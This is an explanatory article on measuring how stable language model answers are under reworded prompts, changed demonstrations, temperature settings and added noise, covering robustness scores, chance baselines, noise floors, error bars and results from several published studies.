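# Testing Language Models Under Varied Inference Configurations: Paraphrases, Demonstrations, Temperature and Noise

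## What is varied, and what each variation stands for

A large language model is a program that takes a prompt, the text sent by a person or an application, and produces a continuation of it. Most published measurements of these models come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. The main figure reported is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. In robustness testing, the tester asks each question several times, each time with a change that should not affect the answer, and checks whether the answer stays the same.

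Testers can make many such changes because benchmarks rarely specify exactly how to ask their questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used benchmark, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, each with four answer choices, one of them correct. A tester may place up to five worked examples before each question, taken from a separate set that does not count towards the score. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) points out that MMLU otherwise puts few restrictions on the prompt, which makes accuracy figures hard to compare across models. Two laboratories can publish different scores for the same model just because they used different prompts.

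### From a question to a prompt

Suppose a benchmark contains the following item, and the answer key has B:

```
Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Nitrogen
D. Hydrogen
```

Testers usually insert each question into a template, a fixed text with a slot for the question. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) gives several templates for the same four-choice questions. One opens with "Here's a problem to solve:", and the correct reply is a letter. A plainer one gives the question, then the word "Options:" and the list, and the correct reply is the full text of an option. Another begins "I am hesitating between 4 options to answer the following question". For the plant question, the correct reply is "B" under the letter template and "Carbon dioxide" under the plainer one, so a tester who switches between them needs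 a rule for treating the two replies as the same answer.

The prompt may also contain demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the question. They show the model the kind of task and the form the answer should take. They are also called few-shot or in-context examples.

An inference configuration is one complete way of putting a test question to a model. It consists of the wording, the demonstrations, the sampling settings and any added noise. The term comes from *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026), which combined the four kinds of variation described here into 24 configurations. A perturbation is a change to the configuration that should not change the correct answer.

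### What temperature does

Sampling settings need a little mathematics. A model writes its answer in tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

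```
p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)
```

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between logits, which the exponential then magnifies, so most of the probability goes to the token with the highest logit. A large T narrows the gaps and spreads the probability out. At T = 1 the logits are unchanged.

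For the plant question, pretend that only three tokens are in the running: "B" with a logit of 2, "A" with 1 and "C" with 0. At T = 0.6 the three exponentials are about 28.0, 5.3 and 1, which sum to 34.3, so "B" gets 28.0/34.3, or 0.817. The same arithmetic at three temperatures gives:

| Temperature | "B" (logit 2) | "A" (logit 1) | "C" (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
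| 0.6 | 0.817 | 0.154 | 0.029 |
| 1.0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

If the software draws a token at random with these probabilities, the model gives a wrong letter about once in 150 attempts at a temperature of 0.2, a little less than once in five at 0.6, and once in three at 1.0.

"B" ranks first in every row because temperature rescales the scores without reordering them. For this reason, *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes the operation as accuracy-preserving for a classifier that picks the top class. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that temperature can only flatten or sharpen the distribution a model already produces. The setting therefore matters only where the software draws tokens at random. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable next token. The formula is undefined at T = 0, where it would divide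 by zero, and programs that accept a temperature of zero usually decode greedily. Some testers skip generation and take the most probable option as the answer, which temperature cannot change.

Random sampling affects longer answers more, because the model appends each chosen token to the text and computes the next set of scores from the result. One unlikely draw early in a written-out solution can therefore change everything after it. A model might reach "B" in one run and "A" in the next because the third word was different.

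### One question, four kinds of variation

A paraphrase rewords the template or the question without changing its meaning. The plant question might become "During photosynthesis, which gas do plants absorb?", or the instruction above it might change from "Answer the following question" to "Pick the correct option". Testers write the alternatives by hand or have another language model write them, which is cheaper. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sorts changes into morphology (word forms), syntax (sentence structure), lexicon (word choice), mixtures of syntax and lexicon, discourse (overall arrangement of the text) and other changes. Replacing "take in" with "absorb" is a lexical change, and moving "during photosynthesis" to the front is a syntactic one. Two studies described as having "paraphrased the prompt" may therefore have changed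 it in rather different ways. The ten prompts behind NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models by consistency, vary in the level of detail requested and in whether the question comes at the beginning, middle or end.

Changing the demonstrations does not change the wording of the plant question. The tester puts two solved examples before it, perhaps one on the boiling point of water and one on the largest planet, then runs the question again with four examples or with different ones.

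To vary temperature, the tester sends the same prompt at two or more settings. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used 0.2 and 0.6, while *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) covered a wider range, with greedy decoding, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The size of the effect depends on the settings chosen. In the three-token example, moving from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the chance of a wrong letter from under 1% to 18%, while moving from greedy decoding to 0.1 would barely change it.

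Prompt noise consists of added or altered characters that carry no information about the task. The plant question might arrive as "Whihc gas do plnats take in for photosynthesis?", or with a tab in place of every space, or like this:

```
x7Qd0 vvK2 mz9  Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?  p4Lw 81ne Rt
```

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues attached strings of 70 characters at the beginning and the end. A related technique puts longer, readable but task-irrelevant text before the question, such as several paragraphs about railway timetables when the question is about plants.

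Each of these procedures is a stand-in for something that happens outside the laboratory:

| Kind of variation | How testers produce it | Real situation it should simulate | Who decides it in a finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Reword the template or question, by hand or with a language model | Different users word the same request differently | The user, for the question; the developer, for any surrounding template |
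| Demonstrations | Change the number, choice or order of solved examples | Developers pick different examples when they build an application | Usually the developer |
| Temperature | Send the identical prompt at several sampling settings | Providers and developers run the same model with different settings | The provider or the developer |
| Noise and irrelevant text | Insert typos, tabs, random strings or unrelated passages | Users mistype, paste in debris from other documents, or leave clutter in a long conversation | The user, or whatever software assembles the prompt |

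The third column gives what each variation is meant to stand for. Checking how closely the generated inputs resemble real ones requires records of real use.

### Four variations, different in nature

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues write that their configurations "reflect naive user inputs in real-world settings". That description fits paraphrases and noise, which change what a user sends, but it fits demonstrations and temperature poorly. Chat users rarely supply solved examples. A developer chooses them once, before release, and can then keep them fixed. If accuracy depends heavily on the demonstrations, the developer can try a dozen sets and keep the best, but can't control how users will phrase their requests. So a model whose accuracy changes with the demonstrations but holds steady under paraphrase may still serve the public well, provided the developer chose good demonstrations before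 release.

Temperature is less like the other variations because changing it does not change the input. A test that varies temperature measures whether the same prompt yields the same answer when tokens are sampled differently, which is closer to repeatability than to tolerance of different users. Combining temperature and paraphrases in one score mixes two risks, and a reader cannot tell which caused a poor result.

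The situation that temperature tests should simulate is also becoming rarer. By late 2026 the large American providers had withdrawn the setting from many of their models:

- Under OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, a request must leave out temperature unless it sets reasoning effort (how much work the model does before it answers) to "none". GPT-6 Astra does not offer that level.
- Google ignores the parameter from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and plans to return an error for it in future model generations.
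- According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, launched on June 30, 2026, rejects any temperature other than the default. In August the company removed the parameter from the message functions of its Python toolkit. An entry dated November 3 in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) implies that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values.

Researchers can still vary temperature on models they can download and run themselves, and on some older hosted models. On models that restrict this setting, outside testers can only resend the same prompt and see whether the answer changes. Temperature experiments on open models therefore test a setting that many developers building on the leading commercial models can no longer change.

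### The assumption that the right answer stays the same

All of these tests assume that the perturbation changed the presentation but not the correct answer. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers use "metamorphic" tests, which check that two outputs are related in the right way rather than checking one output against a known correct value. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language software in a testing toolkit called CheckList. Its invariance test makes a change that should preserve the label and checks that the model's prediction stays the same. Its directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect, such as adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, and checks that the predicted sentiment does not become more positive. Neither test needs known correct answers, so testers can run both on unlabelled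 text.

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues ran invariance tests on three commercial sentiment classifiers, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, using tweets about airlines. When they added a random web address or username, the classifiers failed 9.6% to 24.8% of the test cases. When they swapped one character with its neighbour to imitate a typo, the classifiers failed 5.6% to 10.4%. The assumption that these changes preserve a tweet's sentiment is safe here, since a random username does not turn a complaint into praise, so every failure is a real error.

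Paraphrasing is the variation most likely to change which answers are correct. Shortening the plant question to "Which gas do plants take in?" seems harmless, but plants also take in oxygen for respiration. Without "for photosynthesis", "A" (oxygen) is a defensible answer, and a test that scores it as an error counts a fault in the paraphrase against the model.

A tester cannot always tell from the type of edit whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning. CheckList includes the pair "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", which ask the same thing, and the pair "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", which do not. Both pairs go from active to passive, but the second keeps the names in their original order. Two classifiers trained to spot duplicate questions failed 97.4% and 100% of the cases like the second pair, although each was about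 91% accurate on ordinary data. Those models were small by today's standards, and a current one would make a much better checker. Still, a study that automatically generates and filters thousands of paraphrases inherits its filter's mistakes, all of which make the tested model look less stable than it is.

The other variations are less likely to change the meaning of the prompt. Temperature cannot change it, because the prompt stays the same. Inserting tabs or random strings seldom does, though a typo in a number or a name can. Demonstrations leave the question unchanged, but a wrongly solved example might teach the model a different task.

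### How these tests differ from attacks

The tests described here fix their variations without tuning them to cause errors, whereas an attacker tries many inputs and builds on whichever comes closest to causing a failure. NVIDIA states that its prompts "are not adversarial or tuned in any way", and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues warn that their conclusions, drawn from light changes that preserve meaning, may not extend to strong adversarial attacks.

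Variations picked without regard to the outcome can be used to estimate how often ordinary differences in phrasing or typing disrupt an answer, as long as they resemble what users send. An attack shows that a damaging input exists. Finding one after ten thousand attempts matters a great deal if someone hostile is looking for it, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

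Some recent work falls in between. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) objects that researchers have mostly built paraphrases to preserve meaning and vary the language, not to find wordings that expose unstable factual knowledge. It calls for paraphrases that are faithful to the original question and also likely to reveal an error. Such a set could be very useful for training a model or finding its weak spots. A model would presumably score worse on it than on unselected paraphrases, and the lower score would not estimate its everyday error rate.

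## How many answers become one robustness score

A robustness test produces a grid. Each row is a question, each column is an inference configuration, and each cell holds 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Averaging down a column gives the accuracy under one configuration, and averaging along a row gives the model's success rate on one question. Testers can reduce the grid to a single number in many ways, and the results differ mainly depending on which average they take first.

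Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a model with an original prompt, and then again with a paraphrase:

| | Right with the paraphrase | Wrong with the paraphrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the original | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong with the original | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but 16 questions flipped, meaning their answers went from correct to incorrect or the reverse.

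### Scores built from accuracies

The simplest scores compare the column averages. Writing A_v for the accuracy under configuration v, the spread is:

```
spread = max_v A_v - min_v A_v
```

The standard deviation across configurations is the square root of the average squared distance between each A_v and their mean. Both scores are zero in the example because the eight losses and eight gains cancel before the tester compares the A_v values. Cancellation also explains why large benchmarks tend to look steadier than small ones. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. Spreads were fairly small over the whole benchmark, but within single subjects they averaged around 10 points for most models.

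Spread also grows with the number of configurations, even if the configurations make no difference. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the prompt, its accuracy in any one run varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The expected gap between the best and worst runs is about 4.5 points for two runs, 10 for six, 16 for 24 and 20 for a hundred. The standard deviation across configurations levels off near 4 points, averaging about 2.3 for two runs, 3.5 for six and 3.9 for 24. Standard deviation therefore makes studies with many configurations easier to compare than spread does, but it doesn't show how bad the worst configuration was.

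The performance drop rate expresses a loss relative to the starting score:

```
drop rate = 1 - (total score, perturbed prompt) / (total score, original prompt)
```

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the drop rate to compare tasks and models that start from different levels. A fall from 80% to 72% is a drop rate of 10%, and so is a fall from 40% to 36%. A negative rate means that the model improved. The rate cannot exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit, because a model that starts near zero can improve to many times its original score. A few extreme values can therefore dominate an average. When Zhu and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B on prompts built to mislead another model, Flan-T5-large, one type of attack produced an average drop rate of −139%, with a standard deviation of 567 points.

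*PromptRobust* is the better source for this measure's formula. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite it in an appendix but print the ratio upside down, with the original score on top. A fall from 80% to 72% then gives 1 − 80/72, or −11%, so a loss looks like a gain. They also apply the formula to each question separately, which puts a zero in the denominator whenever the perturbed answer is wrong. Their chart shows larger drops on harder tasks, as one would expect, so the error is probably in the printed formula rather than the calculation. Their main results don't depend on the formula.

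### Scores built question by question

Strict agreement is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer under every configuration:

```
strict agreement = (questions with K identical answers) / N
```

K is the number of configurations and N is the number of questions. In the example, strict agreement is between 72% and 84%, depending on how many of the 12 questions the model got wrong twice received the same wrong letter both times. A model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as stable. A tester can instead measure agreement in correctness, which is 84% here, but that treats two different wrong answers as a match.

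Strict agreement is also all or nothing. With 24 configurations, a question with one odd answer counts exactly like a question split 12 to 12. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a gentler score, which averages the difference in correctness over all pairs of prompts for each question, and then over questions. If c of the K answers are correct, a question scores:

```
pairwise disagreement = c(K - c) / (K(K - 1)/2)
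```

When a model answers a question 24 times, the share of answer pairs with one right and one wrong is 0.08 if a single answer is wrong and 0.52 if the answers split evenly. The standard deviation of the question's scores varies in much the same way. It is zero whether the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mark these cases separately in their charts.

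Instability (INS) and worst-tail degradation (WTD) replace single answers with probabilities. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, defined both for experiments with irrelevant text. Let s_i0 be the probability of a correct answer to question i with the plain prompt, and s_ij the probability under perturbation j:

```
change_i = (average of s_ij over j) - s_i0
INS      = average of |change_i| over all questions
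WTD      = -(average of change_i over the worst-hit tenth of questions)
```

If each answer in the example is treated as a probability of 0 or 1, INS is 16%. The worst-hit tenth of the questions contains the eight the model lost and two that did not change, so WTD is 80%, even though the spread for the same 200 answers is zero.

Taking absolute values stops gains on some questions from cancelling losses on others, but gains and losses can still cancel within a question. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, one irrelevant passage raises that chance to 100%, and another lowers it to 0%. The average change is zero, so the question counts as perfectly stable under INS. WTD has a different limitation, because a model can't lose accuracy it didn't have. If a model's average accuracy is 4%, its WTD cannot exceed 40%, however fragile its few correct answers are.

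### The number of configurations

Agreement across many configurations is harder to achieve than agreement across two. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering any question correctly, independently each time. The chance that all K answers are right or all are wrong is:

```
p^K + (1 - p)^K
```

The middle column below uses p = 0.97 for every question. The right-hand column has the same average accuracy, but the model always gets 90 questions right and gets each of the other ten right with probability 0.7.

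| Configurations (K) | All 100 questions at 0.97 | 90 questions at 1, ten at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

In both columns, the model's probabilities are the same under every configuration, so its answers vary only by chance. Even so, a tester who used two configurations could report 94% agreement for the model in the middle column, and one who used 24 could report 48%. The expected pairwise disagreement does not depend on K and is 5.8% for equal questions and 4.2% for unequal ones.

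Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used the equal-difficulty formula as their random baseline for 24 configurations. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that models classify as positive or negative, accuracy was 95% to 97%. The baseline predicted agreement of 33% to 54%, but the models reached 81% to 94%. The researchers concluded that chance does not explain the models' consistency.

This baseline is very easy to exceed. The model in the right-hand column scores 0.90 against a baseline of 0.48 simply because its errors fall on ten questions. No other distribution of difficulty gives a figure lower than the baseline, because the curve p^K + (1 − p)^K is convex and its average over unequal questions is at least as high as its value at the average p. Every real benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so a model may exceed the baseline for that reason alone.

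A fairer baseline uses each question's own success rate, p_i. The tester runs one unchanged prompt many times to estimate p_i for each question, then averages p_i^K + (1 − p_i)^K over all questions. If agreement in correctness across configurations is clearly below that average, the configurations have an effect beyond random sampling.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Researchers who study human raters have long faced a similar problem, since two people who label almost everything "positive" will agree often without reading carefully. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Applied to language models, it treats each configuration as a rater:

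```
kappa = (P_o - P_e) / (1 - P_e)
```

P_o is how often two answers to the same question match. P_e is how often they would match by chance, which is the sum of the squared overall frequencies of the labels. In the 100-question example, with "right" and "wrong" as the labels, P_o is 0.84 and P_e is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so kappa is 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

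Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

```
alpha = 1 - D_o / D_e
```

D_o is the observed disagreement between pairs of answers to the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the labels. Alpha also equals 0.50 in the example. It can handle missing answers and weight small disagreements less than large ones. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, use it to check models that label political texts, treating either prompt variants or repeated runs as the raters. For ideology on a scale from 1 to 10, they square the distance between labels, so 6 against 7 counts for much less than 2 against 9. (The formula for D_o in their appendix omits a division by the number of raters minus one, so the result is nine times too large with ten raters.) They take 0.8 as a rough guide to good agreement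 and warn that a stable classifier can still be wrong.

Incorrectly formatted replies may also cause a low alpha. When Barrie and colleagues had a model sort survey answers by political issue, agreement rose sharply once they removed replies that were not in the requested format.

Chance-corrected scores depend heavily on the choice of labels. If the labels are "right" and "wrong", P_e is exactly the equal-difficulty baseline for two configurations. The test with 90 certain questions and ten uncertain ones then gets a kappa of only 0.28, despite 90% agreement across 24 configurations. If the labels are the answer letters, and the correct letters are spread evenly over four options, P_e is about 0.25 and the same answers get a kappa of 0.93 or 0.94. A kappa or alpha is hard to interpret unless the tester states what the labels were and how common each one was.

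### The noise floor

The 16 flips in the first example could have occurred even if the paraphrase had no effect. Suppose the model always gets 64 of the questions right and 4 wrong, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 32 right. Its expected accuracy is 80%, and 16 questions will flip on average between any two runs of the same prompt. With only one run of the original prompt and one of the paraphrase, a tester cannot tell this noise from a real effect.

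Repeating each question reduces the noise but does not remove it. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, and the question is run 20 times in each condition, the measured success rate differs between conditions by about 13 points on average even when the true rate is the same. INS takes the absolute value of each difference, so these false changes add up across questions instead of cancelling. WTD exaggerates them further because it selects the questions with the largest apparent losses, many of which are due to chance.

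Zhang and colleagues estimated the resulting noise floor with a bootstrap, a method that simulates experiments by redrawing from real data. For each question, they had 20 answers to the plain prompt. They drew answers at random from that set, with replacement, and labelled some "baseline" and others "perturbed", although all came from the same prompt. They then calculated INS and WTD as usual, averaged each over 1,000 such experiments to estimate the instability that sampling alone would produce, and subtracted these averages from the observed scores.

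For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, about half of the apparent instability was noise, even though the study ran every question 40 times. The observed INS was 4.6% and the noise floor was 2.2%, which leaves 2.4%. The correction lowered WTD from 20.6% to 10.0%.

Subtracting the floor probably removes too much. Noise inflates an absolute value most when there is no real change and hardly at all when the real change is large, but the procedure subtracts the full amount in both cases. Zhang and colleagues say that it does not give an unbiased estimate. To check WTD, they used half of the runs to pick the worst-hit tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, so that bad luck in the selection would not affect the measurement. This gave 12.0% for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. The split-sample figure was higher than the floor-subtracted one in 31 of the 32 combinations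 of model and benchmark.

The variation between paraphrases can be corrected for chance without simulation. If the tester estimates a rate p from n runs of each paraphrase, chance alone adds p(1 − p)/n to the variance between the estimated rates. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) subtracts that amount and replaces any negative result with zero. At p = 0.5 and ten runs, chance adds 0.025, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so paraphrases with the same underlying rate can look quite different.

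### Error bars

Accuracy itself is an estimate, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions that someone could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population. For answers scored right or wrong, the standard error is:

```
SE = sqrt(A(1 - A) / N)
```

An accuracy of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 72% to 88%. To compare two prompts, Miller's method subtracts the scores question by question and takes the standard error of the differences. For the paraphrase example this gives 4.0 points, compared with 5.7 if the tester treats the two runs as unrelated samples. The measured change of zero therefore has a margin of about 8 points either way, so the paraphrase might lower accuracy by 7 points. With the same flip rate, narrowing the margin to 1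 point would take over 6,000 questions.

A hundred questions under 24 configurations produce 2,400 answers, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than 2,400 independent answers would. Miller recommends grouping related answers when calculating the standard error. On MGSM, a mathematics benchmark that repeats the same questions in several languages, grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Paraphrases of a question are related in the same way, and a tester who ignores this will greatly overstate the precision of the score.

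The variance of an accuracy estimate has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from random sampling of the answers:

```
variance = (variance between questions + average sampling variance) / N
```

Repeated runs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from sampling. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. For questions answered in a single token, a tester can remove the sampling part by recording the probability of the correct option.

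Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steady results with less computation, unless the tester wants to study the lower temperature. In a true-or-false test, setting the temperature to zero makes the model always right on a question it previously got right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it got right 40% of the time. If success rates were evenly spread from 0 to 1, their variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The answers now repeat exactly, but the accuracy estimate is no more precise than one from a single random run per question. Lowering the temperature can also shift average accuracy. If success rates are spread evenly between one third and 1, accuracy rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero, with no change in the model's knowledge.

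### Average case and worst case

Average accuracy over a set of prompts estimates how often someone who picks one of them at random will get a correct answer. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, recommend it to companies that build models, and recommend other scores for other users. A developer who will fix one template before release needs the accuracy of the best template, checked on fresh questions because the winner among 200 templates owes something to luck. For a platform that offers many tasks, they propose a combined score:

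```
combined = maximum * (1 - (maximum - average))
```

On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b scored 0.74 with its best template but averaged only 0.17 across templates, for a combined score of 0.32. The choice of score also changed which model ranked first. On most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the top three by average or by maximum.

Maia Polo and colleagues prefer quantiles of accuracy across prompts. The median represents typical performance, and the 95th percentile represents what an expert prompt writer could achieve. For consumer products, they suggest the 5th percentile, since many customers know nothing about prompting. With 100 templates, this is roughly the fifth-lowest accuracy, so one unusually bad template affects it less than it affects the minimum.

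All of these scores rank whole prompts, so they are of limited use where a single wrong answer is expensive, as when software issues payments without review. An operator in that position needs WTD, the share of questions the model gets right under every configuration. Over 24 configurations, WTD is 90% for the model with ten uncertain questions and 48% for the model with a 0.97 chance of answering each question correctly, although both average 97% on any single prompt. The worst case also matters wherever attackers can keep retrying. But worst-case scores keep falling as testers add configurations, so they mean little without the number of configurations, K.

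### Estimating many prompts from few runs

Running 100 templates on all of MMLU would take 1.4 million answers per model. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues developed, fills in most of the grid by prediction. It borrows a formula from the theory of school examinations:

```
P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(t_v - d_i)))
```

Here t_v measures how well template v works and d_i measures how difficult question i is. The tester runs a small selection of cells in which every template and every question appears about equally often. A logistic regression then estimates t_v and d_i, and the formula predicts the remaining cells. Averaging the observed and predicted cells in each column gives an accuracy for each template, and sorting these accuracies gives the quantiles. Information about the templates, such as a numerical summary of their wording, improves the estimates when there are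 few runs.

On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated performance quantiles across 100 templates using about as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full. The median needed the fewest runs, while the extreme quantiles, which matter most for worst-case claims, needed more.

The basic formula gives each template a single number, so it assumes that a template that helps on one question helps on all of them. The paraphrase that broke eight answers and repaired eight others would get the same t_v as the original prompt, and the predictions would not show the flips. PromptEval can estimate spread, averages and quantiles with little compute, but finding out which answers change still requires running the questions.

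Maia Polo and colleagues also applied it to an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. They wrote 100 versions of the judge's instructions and kept the graded models' prompts the same. 36% of the versions changed the ranking of four models of similar ability. When a judge does the scoring, some of the apparent instability may therefore come from the judge.

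## Experiments that reword the prompt

A paraphrase test can reword either the instruction, which all the questions in a benchmark share, or the questions themselves. A new instruction that misleads the model affects every question, so accuracy can collapse. When each question gets its own paraphrase, some paraphrases help and others hurt, so much of the effect cancels in the average.

### How testers write and check paraphrases

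Most testers have a language model write the paraphrases. Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to produce about 5,000 instructions in three ways. The model rewrote an existing instruction, described the task and then wrote new instructions from the description, or did similar work in three separate steps with solved examples as extra input. One team member read all the instructions and accepted 90% of those for LMENTRY, a set of simple language puzzles, and 84% of those for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The acceptance rate ranged from 79% to 96% depending on the method and the benchmark.

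Discarding the faulty instructions barely changed the models' rankings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, was between 0.95 and 0.99 for the rankings before and after the check. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that testers can skip manual checking. Skipping it is reasonable for averages over a hundred or more instructions, but not for strict agreement, where one faulty paraphrase is enough to make a question count as unstable. If each question has five paraphrases and 13% of paraphrases are faulty, roughly the overall rate here, about half the questions will have at least one faulty paraphrase.

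A tester can also control which kind of change the rewriting model makes. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, trained GPT-3.5 on labelled paraphrases to apply any of 26 linguistic changes on request, such as replacing "should" with "must". The changes did not always preserve the prompt's meaning. One of their successful lexical changes turned "Determine how people feel about this text" into an instruction to decide whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral, which added a list of permitted answers.

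Whether two texts mean the same thing can also depend on context. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which are paraphrases only if the club is not a sports club.

Paraphrases written by people also contain errors. For the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) started from a public collection of handwritten templates and removed those that no model could reasonably solve. In one of these, the model had to say what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the only accepted reply was "other location", a category name that did not appear in the prompt.

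### Early results with reworded instructions

The study by Mizrahi and colleagues covered 6.5 million answers on 39 tasks from 20 models. Sixteen were open models of the time, such as Flan-T5, Alpaca and Vicuna, and four came from OpenAI. The researchers used Kendall's W to measure how well the model rankings agreed across instructions. W is 1 if the models come out in the same order under every instruction and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. The model T0pp came first on one BIG-bench Hard task with one instruction and ninth with another. This is an extreme case, since a task with 150 instructions has over 11,000 pairs of instructions to choose from.

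Changing a single word could change accuracy a great deal. When the researchers replaced "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions to write a word without a given letter, Flan-T5-large lost 28 points of accuracy on average, and the larger Flan-T5-XL gained 46. The individual accuracies they list for this task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the test had one question per letter of the alphabet. With 26 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance, though the 46-point gain is not.

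Some scores dropped too far for ordinary wrong answers to explain. When asked which of two words rhymed with a third, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8% with a comma before the two options and 85% with a colon. Guessing between the two words would score about 50%, so at 8% the model was either picking the wrong word almost every time or, more plausibly, replying with something other than the two options.

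Wahle and colleagues found much smaller effects on average. For each of 120 tasks from 24 families, such as summarization and sentiment analysis, they ran the original instruction and 26 paraphrases on five open models, including two sizes of LLaMA 3. The median gain from a paraphrase was 1.16% and the median loss was 0.87%. Vocabulary changes helped most, with a median gain of 1.26%, closely followed by changes to sentence structure.

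These medians hide large effects in both directions. In summarization, changes to word forms raised the score of Command R+, the largest model, by 23.6% and lowered that of the smaller LLaMA 3 by 16.4%. A rule favoring one kind of wording would therefore not work for every model. With the best paraphrase for every task, the smaller LLaMA 3 would have gained 21.1%, enough to overtake the larger one. Part of that gain is probably luck, because each task's best paraphrase was the top scorer among 27 candidates on only 200 examples.

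Wahle and colleagues tested whether paraphrased prompts work better when they resemble text the model saw in training. They searched a web corpus of 350 billion tokens for the closest match to every prompt. The paraphrases that worked best were mostly no closer to the corpus than the original instructions.

### Reworded questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, kept the instruction fixed and reworded the questions. GPT-4o mini wrote five versions of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. The researchers then tested 34 models, taking the most probable next token as the answer.

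The model rankings barely changed under paraphrasing, with Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrase-based rankings above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. However, the models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, and small changes in score cannot reorder models that are 20 points apart. The result is therefore little evidence that the order of two models with nearly equal scores would hold.

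Accuracy mostly fell when the questions were reworded. Lunardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random mixtures of question versions and compared the original score with the middle half of the results. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse with the mixtures, five showed no clear change and one did better. This count doesn't show how large the losses were, because mixtures would differ from one another by only a few tenths of a point on a benchmark as large as MMLU, and a model can therefore count as worse after a very small loss. As a rough guide to the size, accuracy averaged over all models and benchmarks was about 59% for the original questions and 54% for the first and the fifth paraphrase, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions.

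Individual answers were less stable than the rankings. On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions of a question in 70% to 85% of cases.

A model that picks the same option number every time gets a perfect consistency score, even if most of its answers are wrong. The six weakest models have nearly identical accuracies on each benchmark, between 22% and 27%, which is what such a model would score. This probably explains part of why, among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones were more consistent (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, accuracy and consistency rose together (0.79).

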